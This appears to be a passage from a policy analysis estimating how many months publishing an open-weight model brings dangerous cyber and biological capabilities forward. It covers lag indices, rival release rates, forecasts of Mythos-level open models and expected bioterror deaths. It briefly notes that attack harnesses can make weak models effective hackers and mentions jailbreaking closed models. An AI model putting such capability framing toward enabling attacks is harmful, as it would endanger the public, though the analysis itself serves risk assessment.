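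| Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | Few networks, with no active defenders |
| Cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Combines different cyber skills |
| Progress index, K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | General ability, with cyber skills reduced |

For Model X, the cyber index is probably the best starting point. Writing one working attack takes longer than most of the short tasks but is much less work than a whole intrusion. The general figures average over too many unrelated skills.

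### The forecast that the gap would close on 3 December 2026

In June 2026 a founder of the AI company Doubleword plotted how far open models trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Dborin, 2026, *Prediction*). The plot showed that the gap had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. A straight line through the data, extended forward, reached zero around 3 December 2026.

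Dborin presented the projection from a single index, which had open models catching up by Christmas, partly as a joke and then repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks. The average lag was just under five months, and its trend was almost flat. The main exception was coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, while the gap on most other benchmarks had grown moderately.

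Raschka's figures happen to be for the day the line reached zero. The best open model was then 93 days behind. Dborin's figure should be compared with this one rather than with the 64-day gap at release, because Dborin also looked back from each point in time. The comparison is not a clean test of the forecast, because the indices differ. Raschka chose the Progress Index because the evaluations in the Intelligence Index change between versions. But a three-month gap on a broad index makes it unlikely that open models had caught up in general.

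A measurement on a single day also depends heavily on release dates. K3's lag of 95 days on 27 July means it matched a level closed models had reached on 23 April. If no other open model beat K3 on this index before K3.1 Pro arrived, the gap was 194 days on 3 November and 64 days on 4 November. One or two releases near the end of the period can greatly change the slope of a straight line fitted to such data.

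Other trend estimates disagree even on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and had grown since. Mozilla, by contrast, estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would close the remaining gap of 0.8 doublings in about eleven months. This projection deserves as little trust as Dborin's straight line, because it also assumes that past trends will continue.

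Cloutier and colleagues argue that such lines fail because the gap moves in cycles. A closed developer finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then others work out how it was done and the gap closes until the next jump. An open model took 8.5 months to catch up with o1-preview, which introduced models that reason at length before answering. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to catch up with Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of a period dominated by AI agents. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each cycle, but they have only three cycles and chose the starting models themselves. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, OpenAI's leading model when the agent period began, so starting from GPT-5.2 would make the improvement look smaller.

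### A long lag with no months advanced

A lag does not measure months advanced, because it does not show when the next open model would have come. For example, Ergo had a lag of 175 days by Raschka's measure when Amazon published it on 1 December, but K3.1 Pro had already been out for 27 days and scored higher (337 against 323). For anyone who could run either model and needed only general ability at Ergo's level, Ergo did not make that ability available any sooner. Treating its lag as months advanced would wrongly credit it with nearly six.

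K3.1 Pro had the shorter lag and the larger effect. As of 3 December, no other open model had reached its score, so it had made that level of general ability available at least 29 days early, and that number was still growing. The final number depends on when another developer releases an open model that scores 337 or more, which can't be worked out from Fable 5.1's release date.

The lag can shrink when closed models stop becoming more capable, even if open models are not arriving any faster. According to Cloutier and colleagues, closed developers concentrated during much of 2024 on making GPT-4's level of ability cheaper and faster, and open models caught up.

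The expected eight-month wait for a substitute in the Model X example is an invented figure, so its similarity to the six-to-seven-month lag on Epoch AI's cyber index is a coincidence. The wait might be a few weeks if three open developers each had a model like Model X nearly ready, or more than a year if none did, and the index could show the same lag in both cases.

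## Estimating when another open model would have arrived

To estimate when another open model would have arrived without Model X, a reviewer assumes that Model X's developer keeps the weights private and every other developer carries on as planned. The release then advances the capability by the expected number of months until the small group in the specification could run an adequate substitute. A release may also lead rivals to hurry or hold back their own models, but the reviewer needs to know their existing plans before judging how those plans would change.

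### Leading and trailing releases

If Model X is the first open model to meet the specification for a capability, publishing it makes that capability available earlier by however long it would have taken for another qualifying open model to be released. The next major open model may not qualify, since it could be better in general and still not meet the specification. If a qualifying open model is already out, publishing Model X does not make the capability available any earlier.

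Amazon's Ergo came out 27 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher. Raschka puts the two about three months apart, but this is the difference between their lags behind closed models on 3 December. It does not mean that a Kimi model reached Ergo's score three months before Ergo did. Ergo brought nothing forward on either reading, but the estimate for K3.1 Pro changes. If no other open model reached Ergo's score in between, K3.1 Pro made that score available 27 days early, and a reviewer who used three months would roughly triple the figure.

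Neither figure applies to dangerous capabilities, because models with equal scores on a general index can differ greatly in particular abilities. A model that scores 60 on each of five tests has the same average as one that scores 75 on four of them and zero on hacking. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) argues against averaging across tests for this reason. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but that its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Moonshot AI deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, so Ergo could be better at hacking despite its lower score.

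### Adding up the routes

According to Commey, a substitute can arrive through independent development, theft, leaks, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), access bought through intermediaries, or releases by competing or foreign developers. For Model X, only the routes that let the small group in the specification use the substitute count. The group could use a rival's weights the day someone leaked them onto a file-sharing network, but it would gain nothing if a government stole the weights and kept them.

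Each route has an arrival rate, λ, which is the chance per month that it supplies a substitute, given that it has not done so yet. If the rate is constant, the chance that the route has supplied nothing after t months is e^(−λt), and the mean wait is 1/λ. The world still lacks a substitute only if every route has failed. When the routes are independent, the reviewer can multiply their chances of failure, and multiplying e^(−λ₁t) by e^(−λ₂t) gives e^(−(λ₁+λ₂)t). The rates therefore add:

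**λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + …, and the mean wait is 1/λ**

If two rivals each have a mean wait of eight months before publishing, each has a rate of 1/8 per month. Their combined rate is 1/4, so the mean wait until the first one publishes is four months. The combined wait is shorter because either rival can end it. A much slower rival shortens it only slightly. For example, adding a third rival with a mean wait of 24 months would cut the combined wait from four months to 3.4.

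### The eight-month estimate for Model X

Model X has two such rivals, but there is a 20% chance that neither will publish, for example because a new law forbids it. The group would then have to wait for some slower developer, which would take 24 months on average. The overall mean is:

**0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 24 = 3.2 + 4.8 = 8 months**

This is the same mean as in the first section, which assumed a one-in-eight chance each month, so the added harm is still $40 million. But the spread is different. The median is now about 3.6 months, whereas a constant rate with the same mean would give a median of about 5.5 months.

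The unlikely case accounts for 4.8 of the eight months because, although it is a quarter as likely as the other case, the wait is six times as long. A reviewer who asks an expert when the next such model will come out may well hear "in three or four months", which is a fair description of the median. But multiplying the median of 3.6 months by $5 million a month gives $18 million, less than half the expected harm of $40 million.

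The estimate is also more sensitive to the chance of the long wait than to the rivals' schedules. Raising that chance from 10% to 30% would raise the mean from six months to ten, but the median only from 3.1 months to 4.2. Cutting each rival's mean wait from eight months to six would lower the overall mean only to 7.2 months. A reviewer with limited time should therefore spend most of it examining what could stop both rivals.

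### Finding the rates

Nobody has measured these rates directly. Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 per year for defenders, which imply mean waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years.

The closest thing to a direct record of how soon another open model would have arrived is how long each leading open model kept its lead. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was the most cyber-capable open model when AISI tested it. Kimi K3 came out 41 days later, and CAISI found that it beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 took the lead in August. On 29 October, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was still the strongest open model Irregular had tested.

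Two successors therefore arrived in 135 days, or about 4.4 months, which gives a rate of 0.45 per month and a mean wait of 2.2 months. The calculation has to include GLM-5.3's unfinished lead, because averaging only the two completed leads would understate the wait at little more than a month.

Two arrivals are very weak evidence, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean wait is wide, running from about 0.6 to 18 months. Each successor also only had to beat the previous leader by any margin. Model X cut the cost of writing one kind of attack from about $1,000 with GLM-5.3 to under $50, and a rival would probably need longer to make an improvement that large.

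Counting all major releases gives a bigger sample of less relevant events. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists 18 key open-weight releases from February 2023 to August 2026, or one every two and a half months on average. Many would not have been substitutes for the leading model of the time. Mistral 7B, for example, came out two months after the far larger Llama 2. One way to allow for this when setting the rate assumed for each rival is to multiply its release rate by the chance that a release qualifies. If a developer publishes a major model every four months, and each has an even chance of meeting Model X's specification, its rate of qualifying releases is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 per month.

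An announced release date is better evidence than any average release rate, but a promise without a date deserves less weight. Moonshot AI promised to release K3's weights by 27 July and published them that day, so a reviewer still using an average rate in mid-July would have greatly overestimated the wait.

Lag trends can help when no open model has the capability yet. The best closed models of July 2026 were borderline matches for Model X's specification, and adding the six-to-seven-month lag in cyber capabilities gives January or February 2027. But that estimates when the first open model would catch up. In the example, that first model is Model X, and the next one may come considerably later.

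### Forecasts of an open Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations. Several people then estimated when anyone could download an equivalent. That week, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert estimated that open developers usually reproduce a capability 6 to 18 months after a closed laboratory has it. Lambert was less sure about hacking, because it was unclear how much expert knowledge had gone into training Mythos. In May, Dario Amodei said Chinese models were 6 to 12 months behind and would catch up in that time, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*.

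An anonymous tracker, *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?*, gave an 85% chance that open models would match Mythos in reasoning, software engineering and cybersecurity before the end of 2026. Its method page, *The Metric*, measures how long open models took to reach each of seven scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. That time had fallen from 440 days to 106. The main projection uses only five or six data points.

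A forecast based on the measured cyber lag would have implied a much longer wait. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. Open developers who were four to seven months behind that trend would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 came out in August, four to five months after the Mythos Preview announcement. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) judges that it crossed the Mythos Preview threshold, and Fasano and colleagues also treat comparable models as having arrived. Other results suggest that it fell short. On Epoch AI's cyber index, its six-to-seven-month lag puts it level with the leading models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AsiaOne also reports that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once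 and trailed the leading models.

| Forecast | Period implied | If GLM-5.3 counts as a match | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnects, 6 to 18 months | October 2026 to October 2027, counted from the announcement | More than a month too late | Still open |
| Amodei in PYMNTS, 6 to 12 months | November 2026 to May 2027 | At least two months too late | Still open |
| Anonymous tracker, 85% | By the end of 2026 | Right about cybersecurity | Less than a month left |
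| Cyber trend plus usual lag | March to June 2027 | At least six months too late | Still open |

The gap also depends on the starting date. Cloutier and colleagues think Anthropic may have finished training Mythos in mid-February. If so, GLM-5.3 came about six months later, just inside Lambert's range.

CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026) reported in early September on a later forecast by the consulting firm Booz Allen, which had scored 18 American and Chinese models on hacking. Mythos got 80 points, Grok-4.5 got 49, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 46. Booz Allen expected most of the other 17 models to reach Mythos's level within six months, or by about March 2027. The forecast covers closed models as well as open ones, so it is a poor guide to when the group in the specification would have access.

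In the same tests, Claude Sonnet scored only 13 by itself but performed comparably to Mythos when Booz Allen ran it with an attack harness, which is software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task. A new harness could likewise turn an open model that is already public into an adequate substitute. A list of expected releases would not include this possibility, because it requires no new weights.

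Prediction markets are often of little use here because their criteria are too easy to meet. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5* put the chance of this happening that year at 86%. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, an open model caught up with Opus 4.5 within five months of Opus 4.5's release. But the market only required an open model to beat Opus 4.5 in one major benchmark category, which could be unrelated to hacking.

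These forecasts are most useful if rivals keep publishing, which is the likely case. The ranges of six to twelve or eighteen months do not explicitly allow for a much longer wait, and in the Model X example that possibility accounts for most of the mean wait.

### When the rate changes over time

A constant rate implies that a rival who has been working on a model for a year is no more likely to publish next month than one who has just started. Real projects go through stages, and Commey notes that adding the durations of successive tasks generally does not produce a constant rate. Suppose each of Model X's rivals has to train a model and then test it, and each stage has a constant rate and takes four months on average. The mean wait for each rival is still eight months, but its chance of publishing in the first month falls from 12% to under 3%. The reviewer also can no longer add the two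 rivals' rates, and the mean wait for whichever publishes first becomes five months instead of four.

The expected wait also depends on where a rival is in its release cycle. For the developer that publishes every four months with an even chance of meeting the specification each time, the mean wait is eight months if it has just published a model that fell short. If it published that model three months ago, the next attempt is due in a month and the mean wait is five months.

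The estimate for Model X changes with time, even though both of its cases use constant rates, because each month without a substitute makes it more likely that neither rival will publish.

| Months without a substitute | Chance of getting this far | Chance that neither rival will publish | Expected further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 8.0 months |
| 3 | 55% | 32% | 10.4 months |
| 6 | 33% | 47% | 13.3 months |
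| 12 | 16% | 75% | 19.1 months |

The first section assumed that if the developer waited three months and no substitute appeared, releasing Model X would still bring the capability forward by eight months. The fuller estimate is 10.4 months. This raises the average advance after a three-month delay, including cases where a substitute does appear, from 5.4 months to 5.7. The reviewer should also look for the reason no substitute has appeared, because the expected wait is shorter if a rival has announced a release for next week than if it has stopped publishing weights.

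### Events that delay every rival

Adding rates assumes that the routes are independent, and Commey acknowledges that this rules out common shocks. The 20% chance in the Model X example is a common shock because it stops both rivals together. If each rival instead had a separate 20% chance of dropping out, there would be a 4% chance of losing both and a 32% chance of losing exactly one. Losing one would leave a mean wait of eight months, so the overall mean would be 0.64 × 4 + 0.32 × 8 + 0.04 × 24, or about 6.1 months. Treating the two decisions as independent would therefore cut the estimate by almost two months, even though each rival's chance of dropping out is the same in both versions.

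Temporary shocks work in a similar way. If both rivals had to stop for three months, starting now, their combined mean wait would rise from four months to seven. If only one had to stop, it would rise to about five and a quarter months, because the other could still release a model.

Commey points out that US export controls on chips can hold back models that Chinese developers have yet to train, but those developers can still publish any model they have finished. The controls can also change quickly. In January 2026 the US government began considering some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. In May it confirmed that a worldwide licence requirement still applied to advanced-computing exports involving companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

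New laws are another possible shock. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that both companies were warning US policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed developers stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects that if the United States banned open models above some level of training compute, another country would eventually train and release them. All four 2026 models in Lambert's list of key releases come from two Chinese companies, Z.AI and Moonshot AI. If Model X's rivals came from those companies, an American ban might hardly change the wait for another open model, but a Chinese ban could stop both companies from releasing one.

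Developers can also change their practices without a law. Z.AI delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, which has worked with Z.AI on risk management, said this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). If other laboratories adopted the practice, their release dates would all move back together.

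Moonshot AI's decision to weaken K3.1 Pro's hacking ability could matter more for Model X than a delay would. A weakened model can come out on schedule and beat every other open model on a general index, yet still not be an adequate substitute. If both rivals weakened their models this way, and nobody could cheaply train the skill back in, the expected wait would be 24 months even if neither postponed a release.

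## How one release changes other developers' timing

The eight-month estimate for Model X assumed that both rivals would keep to their plans whatever Model X's developer did, but developers seem to react to each other. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the leading developer's frontier releases come a median of one week after a rival's. Chance alone would produce such a short gap only if rivals released a frontier model about every ten days.

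These reactions can change how long the world would wait for a substitute if the developer kept Model X private, which is the wait the eight-month figure measures. They can also change when later, more dangerous capabilities arrive, which that figure doesn't cover.

| Reaction | Months advanced by Model X | Later capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A rival publishes only because Model X came out | More | Sooner |
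| Withholding Model X prompts someone to build an open copy | Fewer | Little change |
| Rivals train on answers from a hosted Model X while its weights stay private | Fewer | Sooner |
| Rivals fine-tune or study Model X's published weights | No change | Sooner |
| Free weights cut the revenue that pays for new models | No change | Later |

### Publishing in response

Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that after DeepSeek published R1, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and published ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as a reason. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma models as further examples. Gemma is a weak example, because Google published the first Gemma models almost a year before R1.

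If one of Model X's two rivals would publish only in response to Model X, the reviewer should leave that rival out when estimating the wait for a substitute. The mean wait for the other rival alone is eight months, so the estimate rises to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 24, or 11.2 months, and the added harm rises to $56 million.

Withholding a model can also provoke a release. In 2022 the researcher Ben Cottier studied nine language models similar to GPT-3, which OpenAI had kept closed. EleutherAI, Meta and the research collaboration BigScience published theirs, which Cottier saw as a reaction to leading developers' secrecy. Suppose withholding Model X would prompt one such project, which would publish after a mean wait of 12 months, and whatever might stop the two rivals would not stop it. The estimate then falls from eight months to four, mostly because the expected wait drops from 24 months to eight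 in the unlikely case that neither rival publishes.

### From copies of GPT-3 to distillation

Cottier also made best guesses, with wide ranges, of how much sooner various kinds of publication made later work possible. If OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI would have finished its GPT-NeoX-20B model about two months earlier (90% interval one to six months). Meta, which had more staff and experience, would have finished OPT-175B only about two weeks earlier (one to six weeks).

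Cottier expected open weights to speed up downstream work, in which people adapt an existing model to particular tasks, by about half a month. But the weights probably did not noticeably speed up the development of more advanced models. The open copies arrived more than two years after GPT-3, when the leading developers already had better models. Cottier thought that even much earlier copies would not have helped greatly, because computing power and skilled staff were the main constraints.

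Open models now trail closed ones by months, so a newly published model may be better than anything a rival has. Computing power is still a constraint. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Distillation offsets part of that disadvantage, and the essay's rough guess is that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

Distillation needs little data. Developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But smaller models retain less of the original's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Developers who want strong reasoning across many settings probably need large-scale training by trial and error as well as distillation.

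A closed provider can block customers it suspects of distilling its model, but nobody can stop rivals from distilling published weights or using them directly as a starting point. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* repeats hearsay that DeepSeek publishes a nearly frontier-level base model and other Chinese developers catch up by training it further. If this is true, those developers are not independent sources of substitutes, because they would all be slowed if DeepSeek stopped publishing.

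A reviewer can include these effects by adding a second term to the harm estimate. Suppose Model X's weights would help rivals publish a later capability half a month sooner, and that capability causes $20 million of damage a month. This adds $10 million to the $40 million from Model X itself. Nobody has measured this speedup for current models, and Cottier's figures are too old to use for it.

### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot AI

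Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese open models. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official says Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations say it is one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

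Developers may release models later when distillation gets harder. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by 26 November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The source also said that new US limits on renting advanced chips in overseas data centres could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the same two pressures.

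Moonshot AI's figure is for a worst case, since the new rule requires licences rather than banning access outright. A developer whose flagship is late may also still release other models. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that it matched models three or four times as large.

If such limits doubled the mean wait for one of Model X's rivals from 8 months to 16, the estimate would rise from 8 months to 9.1. If they doubled it for both rivals, the estimate would be 11.2 months. Policies that slow other open developers therefore increase the effect of each remaining release, because a substitute would have taken longer to arrive.

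### Whether lost revenue slows later models

A free model limits what closed developers can charge. If a customer values a closed model at $50 a month and the best free one at $30, the closed developer can charge at most $20. A better free model, worth $40, cuts this to $10. The developer then has less money to spend on its next model, but just as much reason to build it, because a new model worth $70 would raise the maximum price by $20 in either case. The incentive weakens only once the free model is worth more than the closed one already on sale.

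There is little sign of such a loss of revenue so far. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds that use of both open and closed models rose sharply after R1, and that demand for AI chips did not fall after either R1 or Kimi K3. But use of closed models might have grown even faster without R1, so a loss is still possible. A reviewer has no good basis for subtracting months for lost revenue.

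Openness could also slow research by removing the prize for being first. In the game-theoretic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. Each laboratory's work then helps its rivals as much as itself, so none can gain a lead and all of them do less research. The effect requires every laboratory to take part, and laboratories have a reason to speed up again if they can keep some research private. Publishing one model's weights falls far short of immediate disclosure by every laboratory.

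### When someone else will release it soon

The first section's five developers can publish equivalent models a month apart, starting with the leader today. At Model X's $5 million of harm a month, the leader's release alone adds $5 million, because the next developer would publish an equivalent model a month later. Compared with a common rule that made all five hold back for 30 months, the five developers together add $150 million. The first figure is correct for the leader, which can change only its own date, and the second is correct for a government, which could change all five.

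The leader's figure also depends on what it expects other developers to do. The figure is one month only if the next developer is certain to publish.

| Chance that each of the other four holds back for 30 months | Months advanced by the leader's release |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 13.6 |
| 90% | 20.5 |
| 100% | 30.0 |

The table assumes the four developers decide independently. The figure stays low until the others are quite likely to comply, because one release is enough to end the wait. If the four act together, for example because a law with a 50% chance of passing would bind them all, the leader's release makes the capability widely available 15.5 months sooner on average, compared with 3.5 months in the table.

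A developer can do more harm by opposing a rule than by publishing. If its lobbying lowers the chance of the 30-month rule by ten percentage points, the expected delay shrinks by three months. That is three times the effect of its release when the other developers are certain to publish.

### The developer most likely to break ranks

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, modelled when a developer would choose to publish. Each developer has a position in the AI race and wants to be as far as possible ahead of its best rival, or as little as possible behind. Publishing brings it outside improvements and a better reputation, but its rivals can also learn from the model. If the others' choices stay fixed, it publishes when:

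**its own gain > the resulting rise in its best rival's position**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading developer has 100 points, the runner-up 95 and a trailing developer 70, and that any of them would gain three points by publishing. If the leader publishes, the runner-up learns enough to gain six points. That puts the leader at 103 and the runner-up at 101, cutting the lead from five points to two, so the leader does better to stay closed. If the trailing developer publishes, the leader gains only one point because it has less to learn from it, and the trailing developer's deficit falls from 30 points to 28.

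Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that when all other developers keep their models closed, trailing developers are the most likely to gain by publishing. They suggest that policymakers could use this result to encourage openness, but it also means that trailing developers are the most likely to break a rule to withhold models. If the last of the five developers broke the 30-month rule as soon as it could, the capability would arrive after four months. In the example, a penalty worth more than two points would deter that developer.

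The model measures scientific progress and leaves out harm, revenue and release dates. Each developer in the model also chooses only once, so it cannot show whether one developer's restraint would lead others to hold back too.

### Is restraint wasted?

*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, questions whether restricting one provider controls a capability at all or only determines who can use it easily. This objection is fair when a leading developer's rivals are certain to publish next month, because holding back would delay the capability's spread by only a month.

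In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) expects restrictions, including common rules, to push people towards unmonitored tools unless governments also provide supervised alternatives. Gomes argues that no single country can contain files that anyone can copy, and compares open weights to strong encryption, which the United States failed to contain with export controls in the 1990s. Gomes also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

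That evidence is about people getting around limits on things that already exist, so it does not show that they could obtain a capability nobody has published. The point about countries is stronger. If a developer the rule doesn't cover would publish the capability after two months, the rule delays it by two months instead of 30. An American rule could easily run into this problem, because Chinese companies have published most of the leading open models of 2026.

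Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and proposes a multilateral body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compliance checks built into AI chips. These checks could help enforce limits on training. A ban on publishing weights would have to deter developers beforehand, because a breach would be obvious but irreversible.

Supporters of restraint reply that a common rule has to start somewhere. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for coordinated release processes and shared accountability, and argues that developers must not release a model if they cannot do so safely. There is no established procedure for this yet. Zhang notes that government bodies recognise limits on open releases as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear way to decide when to impose them.

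If early restraint by the leader makes other developers more likely to hold back, it could add far more than one month of delay. In the five-developer example, raising each of the other developers' chances of holding back from 50% to 80% would increase the expected delay from 3.5 months to 13.6. There is very little evidence that restraint spreads this way. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3's weights on safety grounds, and Moonshot AI later weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but there is no evidence that one decision influenced the other. Withholding a model can also make others more likely to release their own, as the copies of GPT-3 showed.

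A leading developer can limit its losses by promising to hold back its model only until someone else publishes an equivalent. If the next developer publishes after a month, the leader has given up a month's head start, and legitimate users, including defenders, have gone a month without the model. The promise may also make other developers less willing to publish first, because they would soon have to compete with the leader's own release.

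## Putting figures on the harm and benefit of an early month

Model X's added harm of $40 million was eight months multiplied by an invented figure of $5 million a month. Biological misuse is a better example for showing how to estimate monthly harm, because several people have published estimates of its annual risk. Three of these estimates work out to roughly 100, 1,000 and 8,300 expected deaths a month, though not all of them measure the effect of publishing weights.

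### From an annual risk to a monthly one

The expected deaths in a year are the chance of an epidemic that year multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Dividing by twelve gives the expected deaths in a month. If the annual chance is small, it can also be divided by twelve to get the monthly chance. For an annual chance of 1.2%, this gives 0.1% a month, almost the same as the exact formula, 1 − (1 − p)^(1/12), where p is the annual chance. For an annual chance of 50%, it gives 4.2% a month, well below the correct 5.6%.

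The reviewer has to subtract the risk that would exist anyway before dividing the annual figure by 12. If the estimate is 14,000 deaths a year with the capability and 2,000 without it, the capability adds 12,000 a year, or 1,000 a month.

An expected toll of 8,300 deaths a month could come from a one-in-3,600 chance each month of an epidemic that kills 30 million people, in which case nearly every month would pass without a death. The figure covers all the deaths that result from a month of access, whenever they happen. They may come much later, since an attacker who downloads a model in March could spend a year preparing.

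### Three estimates for biological misuse

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records on other subjects for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Multiplying the increase of 1.2 percentage points by 100,000 deaths gives 1,200 expected deaths a year, or 100 a month. This is a minimum, because the estimates cover only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people.

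Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, built an estimate from six quantities:

- how many people have a given level of training
- what share of them could make a virus
- what share the authorities would stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

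The model covers only individuals and very small groups. In its main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase of 12,000 a year, or 1,000 a month.

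In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that releasing the weights of models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, or 8,300 a month. Most of these expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people.

| Estimate | What it compares | Increase in annual chance | Deaths per epidemic | Added deaths a month |
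|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI that passes a virology test, against the experts' overall forecast | 1.2 points | At least 100,000 | At least 100 |
| Righetti | AI that helps with laboratory work and planning, against AI that does not | About 0.9 points | 2.5 million | About 1,000 |
| Greenblatt | Capable open-weight models, against well-guarded closed ones | Somewhat over 0.1 points | About 30 million | About 8,300 |

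### Why the highest estimate is 83 times the lowest

The estimates differ mostly because they assume different death tolls for an epidemic. Those with deadlier epidemics have smaller increases in the chance of one. If the institute's experts had been thinking of epidemics that kill 2.5 million people, their increase of 1.2 percentage points would imply 2,500 deaths a month, which is more than Righetti's figure.

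Greenblatt's numbers fall short of 100,000 deaths a year. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths gives an expected toll of 30,000. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or other attacks would have to account for the remaining 70,000.

Another difference is between medians and averages. Multiplying Righetti's 1.05% by 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000 a year, almost twice the reported 14,000. The reported figure appears to be the median of many simulated results, whose 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000. When results are this lopsided, the average is much higher than the median, as with Model X's wait, which had an average of eight months and a median of 3.6. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for quantities like this, the average is about four times the median. The added deaths would then be closer to 4,000 a month than 1,000,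 and the gap with Greenblatt would shrink to a factor of two.

Six specialists and five forecasters reviewed the model, and their estimates moved the figure in the opposite direction. Their median estimates were 2,000 deaths a year without the AI help and 8,000 with it, a difference of 500 deaths a month. Their ranges were also very wide.

For a release that brought such a capability forward by eight months, the three estimates imply at least 800, about 8,000 and about 67,000 deaths. Changing the monthly chance of a substitute from one in eight to one in twenty multiplied the harm by 2.5 in the Model X example, but disagreement about monthly risk makes a far larger difference here.

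### How much of the risk comes from open weights

The institute's experts and Righetti estimated the harm if AI gains a capability, regardless of who controls the model. A closed model with weak safeguards would cause some of that harm, and even a well-guarded one might cause a little, so only the rest is due to open release. For example, if closed models would account for a quarter of Righetti's increase, a month of open weights would add 750 deaths instead of 1,000.

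Greenblatt's figure is the only one of the three that already includes this subtraction. It compares a world with these open-weight models to one where nobody publishes any and closed models have good safeguards against helping with biological weapons. This comparison nearly matches the definition of monthly risk in the formula for added harm.

The Forecasting Research Institute made nearly the same comparison in its work on safeguards. Its median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if protective measures were also in place. Those measures required leading models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse), and required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

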